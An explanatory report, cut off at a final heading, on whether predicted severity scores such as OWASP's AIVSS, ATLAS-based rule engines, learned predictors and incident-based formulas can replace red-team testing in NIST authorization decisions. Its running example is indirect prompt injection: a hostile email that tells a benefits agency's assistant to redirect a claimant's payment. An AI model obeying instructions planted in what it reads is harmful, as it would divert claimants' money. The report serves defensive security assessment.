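# Whether predicted AI-security severity scores can replace red-team testing in authorization decisions

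## What an authorization decision rests on

In information security, an authorization decision is a named official's formal acceptance of the risk of operating a computer system. Federal law and policy require US agencies to obtain a favourable decision, called an authorization to operate (ATO), before they run an information system. Companies make much the same decision under other names, through a risk owner or a security approval board. The authorizing official, who signs the decision, works mostly from an authorization package, which contains the security plan, the assessors' report and a list of unfixed weaknesses.

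When the system contains a language model, part of that file must cover attacks on the model. The evidence comes in two forms. In a red-team test, people or automated tools try to make the actual system fail as an attacker would, and record the results. A predicted severity score is a number or band estimating how serious a weakness is, computed from documents, configuration or data from other systems without attacking the system itself. Substitution means accepting the score instead of the test result, rather than considering both. Some people favour substitution, some want red-team results in the package, and others would use scores to decide how much testing each system gets. Which position is right depends first on what the official accepts by signing and what kinds of evidence the process already admits.

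### An assistant at a benefits agency

A hypothetical federal benefits agency wants to deploy an assistant built on a commercial language model. The assistant reads claimants' emails, looks up their cases in a database, and can update a case with a new address, a missing document or a new bank account. The model runs on a vendor's servers, but the agency wrote the assistant's instructions, the filter on incoming mail and the connection to the database. The security staff worry most about an email containing text addressed to the assistant that tells it to change the bank account on somebody's case. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

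The agency must follow the process in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is mandatory for federal agencies and optional for everyone else. Its seven steps are prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. The framework is technology neutral, so the assistant goes through the same steps as a payroll system, with a different selection of safeguards, which NIST calls controls.

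The system owner, here the head of the unit that handles claims, rates the harm a failure would cause as low, moderate or high. Suppose the rating is moderate. That rating determines a starting list of controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. The owner's staff then put these controls in place, such as limits on the assistant's database account, the mail filter and a log of every change to a case.

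The authorizing official's role begins well before the authorization decision. The official, or a designated representative, chooses the assessor and approves the assessment plan, which sets out the procedures for each control and the level of effort. The official also decides how independent the assessor must be of the people who built the system. If the approved plan contains no red-team test, the authorization package will contain no red-team results, and the official has in effect already decided to do without them.

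The assessor then follows the plan and reports whether each control operates as intended. If the owner repairs any faults at once, the assessor checks the repairs and adds the new findings without altering the original ones. The owner then assembles the package, which contains the plans, the assessment reports, an executive summary, and NIST's "plan of action and milestones", which lists the unresolved weaknesses and what the agency intends to do about them. Because the assistant handles personal data, the agency's senior privacy official also reviews the package. When an outside firm supplies part of the system, as the vendor supplies the model here, the agency has to make sure the firm provides the information the decision depends on.

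Others can help the authorizing official analyse the risk, but NIST makes the official responsible for explicitly accepting it and does not allow that responsibility to be delegated. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and a real counterpart to the invented agency in this report, the authorizing official is the Chief Information Officer. The official either denies authorization or grants it with terms and conditions and, in most cases, an expiry date.

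By signing, the official accepts residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards. Letteer, a former authorizing official for the Marine Corps, and Sienkiewicz, a former chief information officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency, write in *The ATO Bottleneck* (2026) that the signature affirms that the official has understood and evaluated this risk and finds it acceptable for the mission. According to NIST, the official accepts it for the agency and also for individuals, other organisations and the nation. A claimant whose benefit goes to a thief's account is one of those individuals, and took no part in the decision. An official who cannot describe how the assistant responds to a hostile email would have trouble affirming that they understand the residual risk, unless a score can supply that understanding some other way.

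### Examining, interviewing and testing

SP 800-53A, NIST's companion guide for assessors, describes three assessment methods. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a NIST publication whose procedures derive from that guide, defines all three. Examining means reviewing, studying, inspecting or analysing something, such as a policy or configuration settings. Interviewing means discussing it with individuals or groups. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

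One of their worked examples is a requirement that only certain people or roles hold privileged accounts. An assessor could apply it to the assistant almost unchanged. She would examine the list of permissions on the assistant's database account, interview the administrator who set them, and then log in with that account and try to alter a record it shouldn't be able to change. If the permission list is accurate, this test will usually confirm what the list shows.

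The defence against hostile email is harder to check. Part of it is a sentence in the assistant's instructions telling it to ignore commands in claimants' emails. The assessor can confirm that the sentence is there by reading the instructions, but she has to send test emails to find out whether the model follows it when an email is cleverly worded.

A predicted severity score counts as examination, because whoever computes it reads the design documents, the permissions and perhaps published data without testing the assistant. If the inputs include answers from the engineers, the score also draws partly on interviews. If they include attack results from other systems, those results are one more document to examine, because the tests were not run on this assistant.

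A predicted severity score may not even count as an "examination". In the NIST scheme, an assessment procedure ends in a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied" on a specific statement about the system. A score of 7.8 for prompt injection, for example, contains no such finding, because it doesn't establish whether any of the agency's controls works. The score is more like a risk assessment. NIST lets the authorizing official consider risk assessments when determining the risk, but alongside the assessment report, not in place of it.

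None of this prohibits replacing red-team testing with predicted scores. Ross and Pillitteri do not set an expected number of methods, and they let organisations decide which ones produce enough evidence. NIST describes the SP 800-53A procedures as a starting point that assessors can tailor. It seems that an assessor could examine the assistant's documents, interview its builders, test very little and still deliver a report in the proper form, if the authorizing official had approved that plan.

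NIST also encourages agencies to reuse earlier assessment results, under criteria that each agency sets. The framework's closest equivalent to using another system's evidence is the type authorization, a single package for a system that an organisation deploys in many places. NIST calls for these instances to be identical, with the same architecture, software, types of information and configurations. An assessor who relies on results from assistants that are only similar goes well beyond what a type authorization covers.

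### Severity, exploitability, likelihood and residual risk

NIST's security risk factors are threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact. People who argue about scores often use these four terms interchangeably, but the authorizing official needs to distinguish them.

Severity is how much harm follows if an attacker exploits a weakness, and corresponds to what NIST calls impact. For the hostile email, it might be one month's benefit paid to a thief. Exploitability is how easily an attacker can make the weakness work on the system as deployed, with its particular mail filter, model and instructions. Likelihood depends on exploitability, and also on how many attackers know about the assistant and how often they will try. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

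Some made-up numbers show how far these can come apart. Suppose that attackers send the agency 2,000 such emails in a year and that the assistant obeys 15 in every 1,000. Testers would call that an attack success rate of 1.5 per cent. The result is

2,000 × 0.015 = 30 diverted payments.

Now add a caseworker who must confirm every change of bank account and who catches nine wrong changes in ten. Three diverted payments remain, and that is the residual risk. If the assistant had obeyed 150 emails in every 1,000, the same sum would give 300 diversions without the caseworker and 30 with her. Severity is the same in both versions, one month's benefit each time, while the residual risk differs by a factor of ten. (The sum is too kind to the agency in one respect. It treats the success rate as fixed, and real attackers reword an email that has failed.)

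Red-team testers can measure the 1.5 per cent and check whether the caseworker catches nine in ten. They could largely have worked out the severity without testing, from the size of the payments and the permissions on the database account. So a severity score may be accurate and still leave out the quantity that the official's decision depends on.

In a footnote to SP 800-37, NIST similarly specifies that a deficiency is a vulnerability only if threat agents can exploit it. By that definition, severity alone doesn't establish whether the assistant has a vulnerability. Some scoring systems also estimate exploitability, but nobody may have checked that estimate on the system in question.

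### Where NIST requires an attack

The catalogue's control for penetration testing is CA-8. Tenable's *CA-8* reproduces its text from the catalogue's previous revision, where the control's purpose includes determining how exploitable already identified vulnerabilities are. The same copy assigns CA-8 to the high baseline, the starting list of controls for high-impact systems. For the current revision, Open Security Architecture marks the enhancement CA-8(1), which requires an independent penetration tester, for high-impact systems, but shows no baseline for CA-8(2), which covers red-team exercises. NIST therefore expects penetration testing of high-impact systems, but lets the organisation decide whether to run red-team exercises at any impact level.

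Penetration testing and red-team exercises differ mainly in realism. According to NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, penetration testing may take place largely in a laboratory, while red-team exercises can give a more comprehensive assessment that reflects real-world conditions. The discussion separates technology-based attacks, on hardware and software, from social engineering by email, telephone or conversation. An email that manipulates an AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it reads like social engineering but targets software.

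The meaning of "red teaming" also varies. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems, and treats it as one part of the testing that software engineers have practised for decades. Under the broader definition given earlier, the authorizing agency's own staff or an automated tool can also red-team the assistant. The official therefore has to weigh who ran a test as well as its result.

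For a moderate-impact assistant, the NIST baseline requires neither kind of attack, though the official can add either one. That changes if the vendor sells the whole assistant as a cloud service through FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorizes cloud services for use by many agencies. Cloudaware's *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing* shows that FedRAMP marks red-team exercises for both moderate and high systems. Whether the same assistant needs a red-team exercise could therefore depend on who runs it.

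In 2025 NIST also began work on control overlays for AI, which are sets of SP 800-53 controls tailored to particular kinds of AI system. An overlay can add a control that the impact level alone would not require. Until an agency adopts an overlay that includes penetration testing (CA-8), the authorizing official for a moderate-impact assistant decides whether to require it.

### What AI rules add

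The main federal rule on agencies' own use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum in 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OMB has issued at least one AI memorandum since then. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, which covers unbiased AI principles in procurement.

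The heavier duties in M-25-21 apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's rights or access to government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for adjudicating benefits or determining continued eligibility for them. The presumption covers the assistant if payments stop or continue because of what it writes in a case record. If it only files changes of address, an agency official can explain in writing why the definition does not apply.

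Before deploying high-impact AI, the agency must carry out testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it lacks access to the vendor's model, OMB tells it to test by other means, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. The testing clause does not require adversarial testing or mention attackers, although OMB lists adversarial manipulation among the sources of AI risk elsewhere in the memorandum. The agency could probably satisfy the clause by running several hundred ordinary emails through the assistant and counting the misfiled ones.

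A predicted score would not satisfy the testing requirement on any natural reading, because computing one involves no testing. A low score would not justify a waiver either. The agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement only after determining in writing, from a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that compliance would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. A prediction that the assistant is safe shows neither. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, provided that people can opt out where possible and the agency applies the usual practices where practicable.

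OMB also requires an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer who was not involved in development and the signature of the person who accepts the risk of using the AI. This process is separate from the ATO and does not replace it. If the assistant counts as high-impact AI, the agency needs two risk acceptances, recorded in separate files. Neither set of rules requires a red-team result for a moderate-impact system.

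The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, uses the same NIST framework as civilian agencies, and Letteer and Sienkiewicz note that its governing instruction adopts the framework with some additional rigour. CDAO's *Risk Management*, a readiness checklist from the department's AI office, includes a question on whether the organisation conducts regular cybersecurity audits and stress tests, but because the checklist is a self-assessment, the question is at most a recommendation.

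Outside government, many firms follow the voluntary controls of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which cover enterprise systems in general rather than AI specifically. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* lists the CIS controls that correspond to CA-8, including a standing penetration-testing programme, periodic external and internal tests, and penetration testing of applications. According to CIS, a scan can't replace these live attacks because vulnerability testing stops at finding known weaknesses, while penetration testers exploit them to learn how far an attacker could get and which data or business processes would be affected.

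### Testing a model and testing a deployed system

The most explicit legal duty to red-team is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to conduct and document adversarial testing. The duty falls on the model's maker and concerns the model itself. If a European counterpart of the benefits agency bought access to such a model, the maker would have had to red-team the model, but the agency would still have no red-team result for its own assistant.

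OMB defines an AI model as a component of an information system. A tester who works on the model alone types prompts and reads answers, but the deployed assistant also includes the mail filter, the agency's instructions, the way the software pastes an email into the prompt, the permissions on the database account, and the caseworker who confirms changes. Any of these can make an attack easier or harder. Even a model that hardly ever obeys hidden instructions may do serious damage if it processes thousands of emails a day and can change bank accounts unsupervised. If its account can only read, it may do no damage even if it obeys them one time in ten.

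So the official has to check what the testers attacked in any red-team report in the package. Under one of OMB's suggested workarounds, the agency gives evaluation data to the vendor, which can easily produce results for the vendor's service but none for the agency's filter or database. For the assistant as a whole, such a report is a document to examine, like a predicted score, but it is better grounded because the testers attacked one of the assistant's actual components.

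### Reauthorization after a change

An authorization covers the system as it was when the assessor examined it. NIST defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy posture, and allows such a change to trigger a new authorization decision. Its examples include a new or upgraded application, modified controls, and a change in how the system processes information. New information about threats can also prompt a review, even if the system has not changed.

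Three events in the assistant's first year would raise the question: the vendor replaces the model with a newer version, the agency lets the assistant open attachments, or somebody publishes a new way to hide instructions in an email. Opening attachments is plainly a change in how the system processes information, and the published technique is new threat information. A new model version is not among NIST's examples, so the agency has to decide whether it counts, using its own criteria. OMB's memorandum treats an update to high-impact AI as a significant modification if it meaningfully alters the AI's impact and so makes earlier evaluations misleading. For cloud services, FedRAMP guidance reproduced in ATO Pathways' *CA-6* has the provider list in advance the types of change that would affect the risk posture, for the authorizing official to approve. The agency would do well to settle whether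 a routine model update belongs on that list before the first one arrives.

When a change does trigger an authorization action, NIST tells the agency to target only the controls that the change affects and to reuse previous results wherever possible. A new model doesn't change the database permissions, so the agency can reuse last year's test of them. But every earlier result about how the assistant answers hostile email came from a model that is no longer in service. At each update, the agency has to either repeat the attacks or rely on something other than a test of the current assistant.

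An agency can avoid repeated expiry and renewal by moving a system to ongoing authorization, under which the official reviews a stream of monitoring data. NIST requires that the initial authorization followed a complete review that started from zero, and that the monitoring programme checks the controls rigorously enough and often enough. It expects automated tools to supply much of the data, but warns that they may not produce enough for the official to determine the risk, in which case assessors have to fill the gaps manually. Letteer and Sienkiewicz, who want more automation, give the examples of a tool that verifies least privilege by inspecting access roles and one that verifies encryption by checking settings. Both tools check only configurations, so neither would detect that the vendor's new model had become easier to fool.

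## How AI-security severity scores are predicted

When the vendor replaces the assistant's model and nobody repeats the attacks, the benefits agency needs another way to rate the risk from hostile email. An assessor could fill in a scoring formula, apply a set of rules to the project's files, use a model trained on past ratings, or extrapolate from a small test or from other systems' failures. These methods need different inputs, and their outputs mean different things even when they use the same scale.

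### The AIVSS formula

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system called AIVSS for AI agents. Version 0.8 starts from CVSS, the standard 0 to 10 severity score for software flaws. To produce a CVSS 4.0 base score, an assessor chooses a value for each of eleven metrics, and a calculator turns those values into a number. Five metrics describe how hard the attack is, for example whether the attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs an account, or has to get a user to do something. The other six describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in systems connected to it.

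OWASP's premise is that an agent's powers make an ordinary flaw worse. Its example is SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database query. The flaw is dangerous enough in a passive reporting tool. An agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. AIVSS therefore adds an uplift to the base score and then scales the total down for safeguards:

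uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The term 10 − CVSS base is the gap between the base score and the maximum of 10, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap the uplift covers. The factor sum is the total of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives OWASP's criterion for scoring 1 on each factor, with invented but plausible scores for the assistant.

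| Factor | Criterion for a score of 1 | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Commits actions in production without a human co-signature | 1.0 |
| Tools | Has broad, high-authority tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive the use of tools | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from the environment drive decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely and guards are weak | 1.0 |
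| Opacity | Nobody can trace why the agent acted | 1.0 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory lasts across sessions | 1.0 |
| Identity | Takes on different roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools, control flow or code | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **6.0** |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the weakness in the wild, 0.97 if somebody has published a working demonstration, and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default. It sets this value close to 1.00 because a published prompt injection is usually plain language, which an attacker can reuse without compiling anything.

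The mitigation factor is 1.00 when safeguards are absent or ineffective. It falls to 0.83 when some exist but are incomplete, unreliable or not validated under realistic attack, and to 0.67 when they are effective, validated and consistently enforced. OWASP tells assessors to use 1.00 unless they can demonstrate that a lower value is justified.

Suppose that the hostile-email weakness has a CVSS base of 6.5. (That figure is stipulated, because OWASP has not scored this assistant.) With a factor sum of 6.0 and the default threat multiplier, the uplift is

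3.5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.037,

which brings the total to 8.537. The safeguards determine the rest.

| Safeguards | Calculation | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 8.537 × 1.00 | 8.5 | High |
| Partial | 8.537 × 0.83 | 7.1 | High |
| Strong | 8.537 × 0.67 | 5.7 | Medium |

AIVSS uses the CVSS severity bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. The assistant's band falls from High to Medium solely because the assessor classes the safeguards as strong. Any weakness with strong safeguards would be rated Medium or lower, because the base and the uplift can total at most 10, which limits the final score to 6.7. With partial safeguards the maximum is 8.3, which is still below Critical.

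The ten factors matter less, except when the score is near a boundary between severity ratings. A second assessor might give opacity 0.5 instead of 1 because the agency logs every change to a case, which would lower the factor sum to 5.5. Without safeguards, the score would fall from 8.5 to 8.4 and the rating would stay the same. With partial safeguards, the score would fall from 7.1 to 6.9 and the assistant's rating would drop from High to Medium.

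OWASP warns users that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they put weaknesses in order but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 isn't the same amount of harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells assessors not to average scores and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent, since both are Critical. It also tells them to act on differences that cross a band boundary, such as 6.8 against 7.2, which is hard to square with the half-point disagreement above. (There is also something odd about forbidding averages of numbers that come out of a formula full of additions and multiplications.)

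The 0.67 floor is provisional. OWASP calls it an anchor that the framework's designers agreed on, and expects to recalibrate it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. The caseworker in the earlier calculation cut diverted payments to a tenth, but AIVSS can lower the score by at most a third to account for her. Because the scale is ordinal, nobody can say what reduction in diverted payments that third represents.

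OWASP works through ten illustrative cases, all with the mitigation factor at its default of 1.00. The CVSS base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but the final scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. The order can also change. A cascading failure across several agents has a lower base score than a deepfake impersonation (7.1 against 7.4) but a higher final score (9.4 against 9.3).

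The case most like the hostile email is one in which an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running assistant. Its base score is only 2.1, because OWASP judges the attack difficult and its direct harm low, but the uplift raises it to 7.1. OWASP advises reducing the agent's powers in such a case, because patching the underlying flaw would barely lower the risk. The benefits agency could do this by removing the assistant's permission to change bank accounts, and it wouldn't need an exact score to see why it should. OWASP describes AIVSS scores as one of many inputs to risk management and says they depend on what the assessor enters and on qualitative judgement.

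### Rules over a project's files

An AIVSS assessor must judge the safeguards as a whole and pick one of three values. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) breaks that judgement into smaller ones and ties each to a file that others can inspect. It starts from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems that also lists mitigations for many of those techniques.

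The assessor first scores 62 controls from 0 to 3 against a written rubric. For the control that limits how often a client may call the system, 0 means no limit, 1 a static limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to behaviour. Each control has designated evidence, such as a configuration file or a scan report, and scores 0 if that evidence is missing.

A program then calculates the strength of each ATLAS mitigation from its controls. ATLAS describes its mitigations in general terms, so people have to decide beforehand which controls count towards which mitigation, and whether each control is mandatory or compensating. The mitigation's strength is that of its weakest mandatory control or its strongest compensating control, whichever is lower. Only the strongest compensating control counts because compensating controls are alternatives to each other.

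Finally, the program gives each attack technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3. People have sorted the mitigations for each technique into core ones, which block the main mechanism of the attack, and optional ones, which add further layers of defense. The program checks the following rules in order and stops at the first match.

| Feasibility | Rule |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
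| 2 | At least one core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | At least one core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
| 0 | Every core mitigation has strength 3 and every optional one at least 2 |

An example with invented rules and scores shows how this might work for hostile email. Suppose the core mitigations are screening incoming mail and restricting the database account, and the only optional one is logging. Screening has one mandatory control, the mail filter, which scores 2. It also has two compensating controls, a limit on emails per sender, which scores 1, and an alarm for suspicious patterns, which scores 3. Screening gets the lower of the mandatory score and the stronger compensating score, which is 2. The database restriction scores 3 and logging scores 2. The first rule that matches these scores gives a feasibility of 1.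 If the agency turned off logging, feasibility would rise to 2. If it removed the mail filter, feasibility would rise to 3 regardless of the other scores.

The system's owner separately rates the impact of each technique from 0 to 3. The output lists two levels for each technique and identifies the files they are based on.

Huang and colleagues also formally verified the program using a solver, which searched all possible combinations of control scores for any that violated one of four properties and found none. The properties are that every result stays on the 0 to 3 scale, every combination of scores produces a result, the program applies the rules in the declared order, and raising a control's score never raises an attack's feasibility.

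These guarantees help an official who has to defend a decision, because two people who enter the same control scores under the same policy will get the same levels. But they cover only the arithmetic that converts control scores into feasibility levels. The solver's proof uses no information about attacks, so it would hold even if a mail filter with a score of 3 stopped nothing. The proof also doesn't cover how people assign the control scores, and the two assessors in a small check often differed by one level.

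For their evaluation, Huang and colleagues scored five open-source projects on the 15 controls that leave evidence in a public repository. These controls relate to 54 ATLAS techniques. KServe, vLLM and TorchServe are software for running models, Ultralytics is a computer-vision project, and the cassava example is a demonstration that classifies photographs of cassava leaves. The researchers then hypothetically raised up to eight controls per project to the maximum score and ran the program again.

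| Project | Techniques at feasibility 3 | Techniques at feasibility 0 | Summary index |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 19 → 19 | 2 → 9 | 198 → 184 |
| vLLM | 25 → 25 | 0 → 9 | 232 → 210 |
| Ultralytics | 42 → 38 | 0 → 9 | 298 → 256 |
| TorchServe | 30 → 25 | 0 → 9 | 268 → 230 |
| Cassava example | 54 → 43 | 0 → 9 | 324 → 266 |

The summary index multiplies feasibility by impact for each technique and adds the results. The researchers set every impact at 2 because a public repository doesn't show how anyone deploys the software, so the highest possible index is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. The cassava example starts at that maximum, although nobody had broken into it. It scored 0 on all 15 controls because its repository contained none of the evidence the rubric requires, such as an incident-response plan, which there is little reason to include in a small demonstration.

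All five projects improve, but each still has at least 19 techniques at the top level afterwards. The rules should produce this result because one missing core mitigation is enough for a 3, and the eight controls don't cover every core mitigation.

The researchers also made two real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automated inventory of software components and an automatic code scan. KServe's score for vulnerability scanning rose from 0 to 3 based on one new workflow file. In each project, the feasibility score of one technique fell from 1 to 0. The method therefore responds to actual engineering work, but the experiment can't show whether either copy became harder to attack.

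The levels also depend heavily on the mapping from controls to mitigations. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all five projects were at 324 both before and after the improvements. When they treated all controls as alternatives to one another, the index fell further than under the original mapping. They describe the mapping as a governance choice and recommend checking that a policy doesn't push nearly every technique to the same level. An agency that adopted the method would in effect set the strictness of its scores by choosing a mapping before scoring.

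They define feasibility as what an attacker could do given the controls in evidence, assuming the attacker already has the necessary access and can keep trying. They state explicitly that it is not a probability, a likelihood or a forecast of incidents. They also acknowledge that relying on public repositories probably makes projects look worse than they are, because many safeguards aren't visible there.

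The benefits agency could do better on that last point, since it can inspect its own internal records. It would need to, because none of the five results reflects the safeguard that matters most for hostile email. That safeguard, an input filter against prompt injection, is on the full list of 62 controls but isn't among the 15 in the evaluation.

### Models trained on past ratings

Both methods described so far need somebody to write the rules. A learned predictor is instead trained on weaknesses that people have already rated, to find patterns that also apply to new ones. The training data usually comes from the CVE list, a public register that gives each known software flaw an identifier. The US National Vulnerability Database adds CVSS scores to the entries.

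Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) build such a predictor as a proof of concept in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. They arrange the records as a graph, a network of linked nodes. Each node is a flaw, an affected product, or a reference page. Each flaw also has a numerical summary of the words in its description, which gives distinctive words more weight than common ones.

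The model is a GraphSAGE graph neural network. At each layer, it updates a node's numbers by combining them with a summary of its neighbours' numbers. After one layer, a flaw's numbers reflect the products it affects, and after two, they also reflect other flaws in those products. A final layer turns the result into a risk score. A sparsely described flaw in a library with a long record of serious bugs could therefore get a high score solely because of that record.

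What the network predicts depends on the scores it trains on. Foundjem and colleagues calculate these as

risk score = 0.5 × base score + 0.3 × exploitability score + 0.2 × impact score,

and take all three from CVSS version 2. The base score is itself calculated from the exploitability and impact scores, so the formula counts each of them twice. After substitution, exploitability and impact end up with roughly equal weight, whereas CVSS version 2 gives impact one and a half times as much. The target is therefore a reweighted CVSS score. Even a perfect network would only reproduce, for a new flaw, the number that this formula would give once an analyst had rated the flaw. The researchers do feed in other information about attacks, including groupings by attack success rate, but as inputs to the prediction and not as the quantity to predict.

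The vulnerabilities in the training data also differ from attacks by hostile email. In the machine-learning repositories that Foundjem and colleagues examined, the most common vulnerabilities were denial of service, improper input validation and buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. These are ordinary software bugs with a location in the code and usually a patch. An assistant that obeys a hostile email may contain no such bug. A network trained mostly on these bugs therefore has little relevant data for rating that assistant, although it could still be useful for the conventional software around the model.

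A language model can produce a CVSS score without a graph. The assessor gives the model a description of the weakness and the definitions of the metrics, and asks it to choose a value for each metric. The standard calculator then computes the score from those values. The result is easier to check than a graph network's output because a person can read the eleven choices and dispute any of them.

For the hostile email, some choices are easy because the attacker works over a network and needs no account at the agency. Others depend on facts that a short description would probably omit. The scorer must decide whether the case database is part of the vulnerable system or a separate system that the attack goes on to affect, and whether one redirected payment is a low or a high loss of integrity if the same email would work on thousands of cases. A language model will choose a value even when the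 description doesn't settle the matter, and the finished score doesn't show which values were guesses.

Foundjem and colleagues use language models for a related task, sorting CVEs into eight threat classes. A smaller model first estimates how well each class fits the description. If its confidence in the best class is below 0.60, a larger model, GPT-4o, reviews the decision and writes a justification. In one example, a flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing models, let two models share effectively the same name. The smaller model labelled it model extraction, which means stealing a model, with a confidence of 0.52. GPT-4o relabelled it model repository poisoning, because users might load the wrong model and nothing in the record suggested theft.

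In that example, GPT-4o's input included a CVSS rating as well as a description, and the stated impact on integrity helped it choose the label. A model asked to assign the rating wouldn't have that information. Neither model would have any input for a weakness that nobody has described.

### Extrapolating from other systems and small tests

Extrapolation starts from failures that have already happened, either in other systems or in a limited test of the system being scored. The crudest version counts incidents. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring formula that estimates likelihood from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. It sorts incidents into 29 vulnerability groups and ranks the groups by frequency. Groups in the top quarter get a likelihood of 5 out of 5. Prompt injection gets a 5 because it is the third most frequent group,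 with 42 incidents.

The likelihood is then the same for every system exposed to prompt injection. It would be 5 for the benefits assistant with or without a mail filter. The count also lacks a denominator, because the database doesn't record how many systems faced such attacks without an incident. (The counts themselves are a little puzzling. The researchers describe sorting more than 1,200 incidents into the groups, but the figures in their table add up to 624.)

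CORTEX multiplies likelihood L by an impact rating I, also out of 5, and passes the product through a curve:

U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

The constant k sets how steep the curve is. The other inputs are adjustments between 0 and 1 for the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation, technical exposure, exposure to the public, and the risk left after safeguards. The final score is a weighted average of U and the five adjustments, and an organisation can choose the weights. Details of the particular system enter the score mainly through the adjustments, which people have to assign by judgement, much as they do in AIVSS.

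The curve is steepest at the bottom and nearly flat at the top, so it seems to squeeze the most serious combinations together, although Muhammad and colleagues say it amplifies them. For example, if L × I is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and k is 4, one of the steeper settings they suggest, an increase in L × I from 0.2 to 0.4 raises U from 0.55 to 0.80. An increase from 0.8 to 1.0 raises U only from 0.96 to 0.98.

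To represent uncertainty, Muhammad and colleagues repeat the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different inputs and report the median and the 90th percentile. For example, they draw likelihood from a range 10 per cent either side of its starting value. The spread of the results shows how sensitive the score is to the chosen ranges. It doesn't measure how much attackers' success varies from one system to another, so the 90th percentile is not a reliable estimate of a near-worst case in practice.

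A more informative extrapolation uses attack results from similar systems. Suppose that nine other agencies have red-teamed email assistants and found attack success rates between 0.5 and 12 per cent. If the benefits assistant can be treated as a tenth draw from the same population, there is a one in ten chance that it is worse than all nine, because each of the ten is equally likely to be the worst. This holds however the rates are distributed, provided the ten systems are interchangeable as far as anyone knows. They are no longer interchangeable once the assessor learns that only this assistant can change bank accounts, or that it runs on a model none of the others use.

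The assessor can also extrapolate from a small test of the assistant itself. The result is only partly a prediction by the definition used here, because somebody has attacked the system, but most of the claim concerns attacks that nobody has tried. Suppose that testers send 300 hostile emails and the assistant obeys none of them. If the attacks' true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate at roughly 3 ÷ n after n attempts with no successes.

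With 2,000 hostile emails a year, a rate of 1 per cent means 20 diverted payments before any caseworker checks them. So an assistant could pass a test of 300 emails without a failure and still do a fair amount of harm, and a smaller test could miss more. An assistant that obeys 15 emails in every 1,000, as in the earlier calculation, would pass a test of 100 without a failure about 22 per cent of the time.

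Testers can learn more from the same number of emails if they measure how likely each one is to work. They can send one email many times and count the successes, or calculate its chance of success from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible replies, if the vendor makes those available. Most of the chances will be tiny, so the forecaster concentrates on the few highest and on how the maximum grows as the test gets larger. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels.

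Suppose that the most effective of 10 emails works one time in a million, the most effective of 100 works one time in 100,000, and the most effective of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of emails makes the best of them ten times as effective. If that pattern continues, the best of 100,000 emails would work one time in 100, and the best of a million one time in ten. Someone who sent each of the 1,000 test emails once would almost certainly have seen none of them work, and so would have had no evidence of this pattern.

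The forecast depends on the pattern continuing well beyond the data and on future emails resembling the test emails. The second condition is more doubtful for security, because an attacker who rewrites an email until it works isn't sampling at random, and a new way of hiding instructions may not resemble any email in the test.

### Which methods assume that a weakness exists

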